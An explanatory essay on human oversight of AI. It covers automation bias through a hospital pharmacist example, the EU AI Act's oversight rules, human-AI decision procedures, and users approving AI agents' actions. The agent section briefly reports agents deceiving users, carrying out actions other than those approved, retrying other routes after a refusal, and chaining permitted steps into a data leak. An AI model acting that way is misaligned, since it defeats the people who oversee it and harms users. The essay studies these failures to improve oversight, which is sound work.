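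The pharmacist has barely become better at telling right doses from wrong ones. Sensitivity (d′) rises only from about 1.4 to 1.5, while the threshold for accepting a dose falls from −0.95 to −1.58. The pharmacist already followed 95% of the right advice, so that rate had little room to rise and reached 99%, while the follow rate on wrong advice rose from 60% to 80%. When someone already accepts nearly all the right advice, lowering their threshold mainly leads them to accept more wrong advice.

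Total errors are a poor way to judge an overseer because they treat both kinds of error as equally bad. If that were true, the hospital should not have a pharmacist check the doses at all, since the AI alone makes only 100 errors. Ignoring salaries, the AI alone is best if an uncaught error is less than about 5 times as bad as a needless override. The relaxed pharmacist is best if it is between about 5 and 19.8 times as bad, and the wary one is best above that.

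The share of overrides that were justified is also misleading. It rose from 7% (40 of 535) before the session to 17% (20 of 119) afterwards, so a manager who checked only the overrides would conclude that the pharmacist's judgement had improved. The manager would see the harm only by looking for errors among the doses that the pharmacist accepted.

### What the law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" systems. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires that people can oversee these systems effectively while they are in use. Providers must supply them in a way that enables overseers to:

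- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and watch for unexpected behaviour
- interpret its output correctly
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system automatically or too much
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, sets them to begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product legislation in Annex I. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and public authorities must make systems intended for public authorities comply by 2 August 2030.

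Knowing about automation bias may not help much by itself. The experiments on warnings suggest that people can use a warning when they can easily check the answer, but otherwise behave much as they did before. A pharmacist who knows about automation bias still needs the patient's weight and kidney function to recognize a wrong dose.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* objects that the law puts the awareness duty on providers, although a system's design and the setting in which people use it also cause the bias. The company that sold the dosing system can warn about overreliance, but the hospital decides whether the pharmacist has ten seconds or two minutes for each prescription. However, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the Act also requires organizations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them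 the necessary support.

Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Its most concrete safeguard applies to remote biometric identification, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. (EU or national law can lift this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the rule disproportionate.)

If two people each missed 60% of wrong matches, like the wary pharmacist, and their misses were independent, both would miss only 36%:

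0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

If each person missed 80% of errors, as the relaxed pharmacist does, both would miss 64%. The second check is worth having in either case, but it doesn't make up for the lost vigilance. The benefit would be smaller if the same misleading resemblance fooled both people. A second check also blocks more correct matches, because either person can reject one. If each wrongly rejects 5%, nearly 10% would be blocked instead of 5%.

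### Can people do the job?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people cannot reliably do the oversight they require. He argued that the policies therefore make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms. In his view, having a human overseer gives everyone a false sense of security and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm the algorithms cause.

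Green proposes making institutions responsible instead. Before the public reviewed its plan, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed human oversight works.

The best reply is that people do sometimes catch errors on the job. Green himself discusses research by De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), which found that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. These were trained people making real decisions, so the result is stronger evidence than another experiment in which online participants fail to spot fake reviews. The staff probably succeeded because people who handle reports of abuse or neglect know things about a case that a risk score leaves out.

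This reply shows that oversight can work, but not that it will work wherever a law requires it. An official who sees the same data as the algorithm and has two minutes for each case lacks the advantages that the Allegheny staff probably had. Green's demand for evidence about each form of oversight is still reasonable, and the Allegheny study is a good example of the evidence an agency could offer.

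### Keeping human and AI judgments separate

If trust can make overseers less vigilant, one option is to hide the AI's answer until they have given their own. Berger and colleagues tested a procedure that does this and uses a second person to break ties. Its advantage over giving people the AI's advice came entirely from cases in which the AI was right, where its final answers were correct about 10 percentage points more often. When the AI was wrong, the procedure's answers were correct about 12 points less often than those of people who received advice, and about 17 points less often than those of people working without AI.

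The voting rule explains much of this. On a yes/no question, two people can outvote a wrong AI only if both of them are right. Suppose each person is right 70% of the time, independently of the other and of the AI:

share of the AI's errors corrected = 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%

share of the AI's right answers kept = 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 91%

One of these people working alone would be right on 70% of the cases the AI gets wrong. The vote lowers accuracy on those cases by 21 percentage points and raises it by 21 points on the cases the AI gets right, so it helps overall when the AI is usually right and all errors are equally bad. In practice, the same cases tend to mislead both people and AI, so the second person often confirms the AI's error.

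The biometric rule works the opposite way, since one doubtful person is enough to stop a match. A hospital could combine the two ideas by having the pharmacist choose a dose before seeing the AI's and holding the prescription whenever they differ. This would stop any AI error where the pharmacist had chosen a different dose. It would also hold every prescription that the pharmacist got wrong and the AI got right, so it suits tasks that people already do well and cases where a delay does little harm.

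How well people do the task on their own matters for the original procedure too. Berger and colleagues also compared it with advice that came with explanations, and it was clearly better in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in three. All three involved spotting fake hotel reviews, a task where people on their own barely beat chance.

The tie-breaker's skill makes a large difference. Berger and colleagues sorted people in five of the datasets by skill. The weakest third did 17 points better with a highly skilled tie-breaker than with AI advice, but about one point worse with a low-skilled one. Since most cases never reach the tie-breaker, an organization could reserve its most experienced people for that role.

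### Sending people the uncertain cases

Another approach is to use the AI's decision when its confidence is high and send the other cases to people. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, worked out which cases to send by measuring how accurate people are at each level of AI confidence.

In an online experiment, people judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o, which had no internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers calibrated these estimates. Participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each right answer and a chance of winning $20.

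In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's probability for 30 statements each. When it was 50%, they were right 62% of the time, so they clearly added something. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow the AI every time. The researchers then tested five arrangements with new participants, including these four:

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
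| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

The AI alone would have scored about 73.3%. Dividing the statements between people and the AI worked significantly better than having either the AI or people who could see its probability judge them all. On the uncertain statements, showing people the probability added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The gain came from deciding who handled which statement, which didn't require anyone to trust the AI more.

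The experiment also casts doubt on whether reassuring people about an AI would fix underreliance. According to the researchers' model of how participants formed their beliefs, people gave the AI's probabilities about the right weight but were overconfident in their own information. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. If the model is right, telling participants how good the AI was would have addressed a belief that was already reasonable.

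If people review only the cases where the AI's confidence is low, no one sees the mistakes it makes with high confidence. But people who review every case may not look hard at those mistakes either. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% probability of being true than when it gave it 50%.

The cut-offs of 33% and 69% also treat all errors as equally bad. Where an uncaught error is expensive, people should review many more cases. A review is worthwhile if the errors it is likely to prevent would cost more than the review. Suppose the pharmacist's review catches 40% of wrong doses, an uncaught one costs £1,000 on average, and each review costs £2, including any needless overrides. The hospital should then send the pharmacist every dose on which the AI is less than 99.5% confident, because at that level the expected saving (0.005 × 0.4 × £1,000) equals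 the £2 cost of a review. This works only if the confidence scores are accurate, and they may not be for unfamiliar patients.

People may also have less to add as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best arrangement would still send some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. The estimate is based on the earlier participants' behaviour and covers only average accuracy on one task. A few very serious errors could still justify having a reviewer.

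### Evidence without a verdict

Google DeepMind has tried a similar division of work for overseeing AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) used people and an AI to check the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model. The AI checker searched the web and produced 50 verdicts on each sentence. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of verdicts that agreed with it.

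The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority vote of human raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the human answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then asked whether the AI could help people with these harder sentences, although it was worse at them than people were. They compared nine kinds of help with no help, using separate groups of about 72 people.

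Search results and quotations from web pages worked best. People weren't shown the AI's verdict, but when it was right, this evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, people were right 64.0% of the time with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing another group an argument for each verdict made no clear difference either way.

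As in the maze experiments, people did best when they had something to check. A quotation from a reliable page may be useful even when the AI has misread it, because the quotation can contradict the AI's conclusion.

Combined accuracy reached 91.3% with majority votes from raters who had the evidence, up from 89.3% with unaided ratings. Practice may explain part of this improvement, because the unaided ratings came from the first round and many of the same people could take part again later. In a further round, unaided individual raters were right 82.7% of the time across all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first. In that further round, the evidence made no detectable difference on the harder sentences, and the version with verdicts and confidence scores made people less accurate. An organization would therefore need to keep testing its overseers' tools as the overseers gain experience.

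By the published figures, the AI was wrong about roughly 236 sentences, of which about 111 went to people. The other 125 went through without review, so even perfect reviewers could have raised accuracy only to about 93.5%. But about 40% of the sentences people reviewed contained an AI error, compared with 12% of all sentences, so their time was much better used.

Suppose the hospital could sort prescriptions equally well, so that the least certain 15% contained half of the wrong doses. If the wary pharmacist reviewed only those 1,500, they would catch 20 of the 50 errors and needlessly override about 73 right doses. They would catch as many errors as after the training session, with fewer needless overrides and 85% less work. They could use some of the time saved to check each dose more thoroughly. But 50 wrong doses would never reach the pharmacist, so if errors did enough harm, reviewing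 everything with the original wariness would still be better.

### Approving the actions of AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. Many agents ask the user for permission before some of these actions, which makes the user an overseer, often without training.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let actions go ahead automatically, for example by turning on "YOLO mode", in which the agent never asks for approval. The researchers explain that users may otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases, including some of the same 80, the prompt was uninformative. For instance, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows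 any code in the file to run.

These reports all describe something going wrong, so they don't show how often a prompt prevented damage, but they do show that people can stop reviewing without having come to trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that their oversight varied with time pressure as well as risk and trust, and warns that repeated approval may be a sign of fatigue. An agent that treated every approval as a preference would misinterpret a tired user's approvals. Measures that adapt to a user's trust would also miss this problem, because someone can distrust an agent and still click "allow".

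Even an attentive user may be unable to judge an agent's action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed may lie outside the action itself. For example, an agent might export a customer list, compress the file and then send an attachment to an outside supplier. Each request could look reasonable, and only someone who remembered the export would see that the attachment leaks customers' data. The paper also cites research in which people rarely noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them, and other work showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one the agent carries out.

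A series of actions can make errors easier or harder to stop. If a harmful plan needs three visibly bad steps and the user has a 40% chance of rejecting each one, the chance of stopping it somewhere is 78%:

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 0.78

But if the agent needs only one bad step, and responds to each refusal by trying another route, the user has to reject every attempt. The chance of rejecting three in a row is only 6%:

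0.4³ ≈ 0.06

The practitioner study therefore recommends letting users rule out an entire approach as well as deny a single action.

Asking users for approval less often would reduce fatigue. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment with two alternatives to having users approve every action, using a simulated day in which an assistant takes 18 actions. In one, the assistant asks only when it is unsure whether an action fits the request. This resembles selective automation and has the same weakness, because an assistant that is confidently wrong won't ask. In the other, the assistant follows rules that users wrote beforehand. This lets people decide when they are not in a hurry, but rules can't easily cover a harmful combination of permitted actions that nobody foresaw.

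### From the laboratory to the job

The calculation based on follow rates and losses applies to any overseer whose decisions are either right or wrong. The finding that people need something they can check should also hold in other settings, since it fits both the maze experiments and DeepMind's more realistic task. The rates at which people catch errors are much less likely to hold.

One reason is that experiments need frequent errors. If the AI in the used-car experiment had been wrong on 1% of listings rather than 25%, about 85% of participants would have seen no errors among their 16 cars. A reviewer who meets an error every few minutes may well stay more alert than one who meets an error every other day, so experiments could easily overstate how many errors a real overseer would catch.

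Professionals also often know more than online participants and have more to lose from a mistake, which could make them more likely to catch errors. But they may have a queue of cases, a manager who dislikes delays, and paperwork for every override, which could discourage them from overriding the algorithm.

For AI agents, an error rate per approval is not enough, because the harm from a mistake varies by action. Deleting a file by mistake is a nuisance if there is a backup, but may be a disaster if it was the only copy. Besides accepting or rejecting an action, users can also ask a question, restrict the agent's access or undo an action. It makes more sense to measure whether the whole task ended in harm and how often the user needlessly delayed it.

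An employer can measure an overseer's catch rate by slipping known errors into the work, with safeguards to stop them if the overseer doesn't. Distinguishing a 40% catch rate from a 20% one with reasonable confidence takes about 80 errors before a change and 80 after it. At the hospital's natural error rate, that would mean checking about 8,000 prescriptions both before and after the change, and someone would have to find every error the pharmacist missed. Planting errors makes the test much quicker, but planting too many will make the pharmacist more watchful than usual. When the overseer is checking an AI agent, some of the planted errors should be whole tasks in which each step looks acceptable and only the combination does harm.
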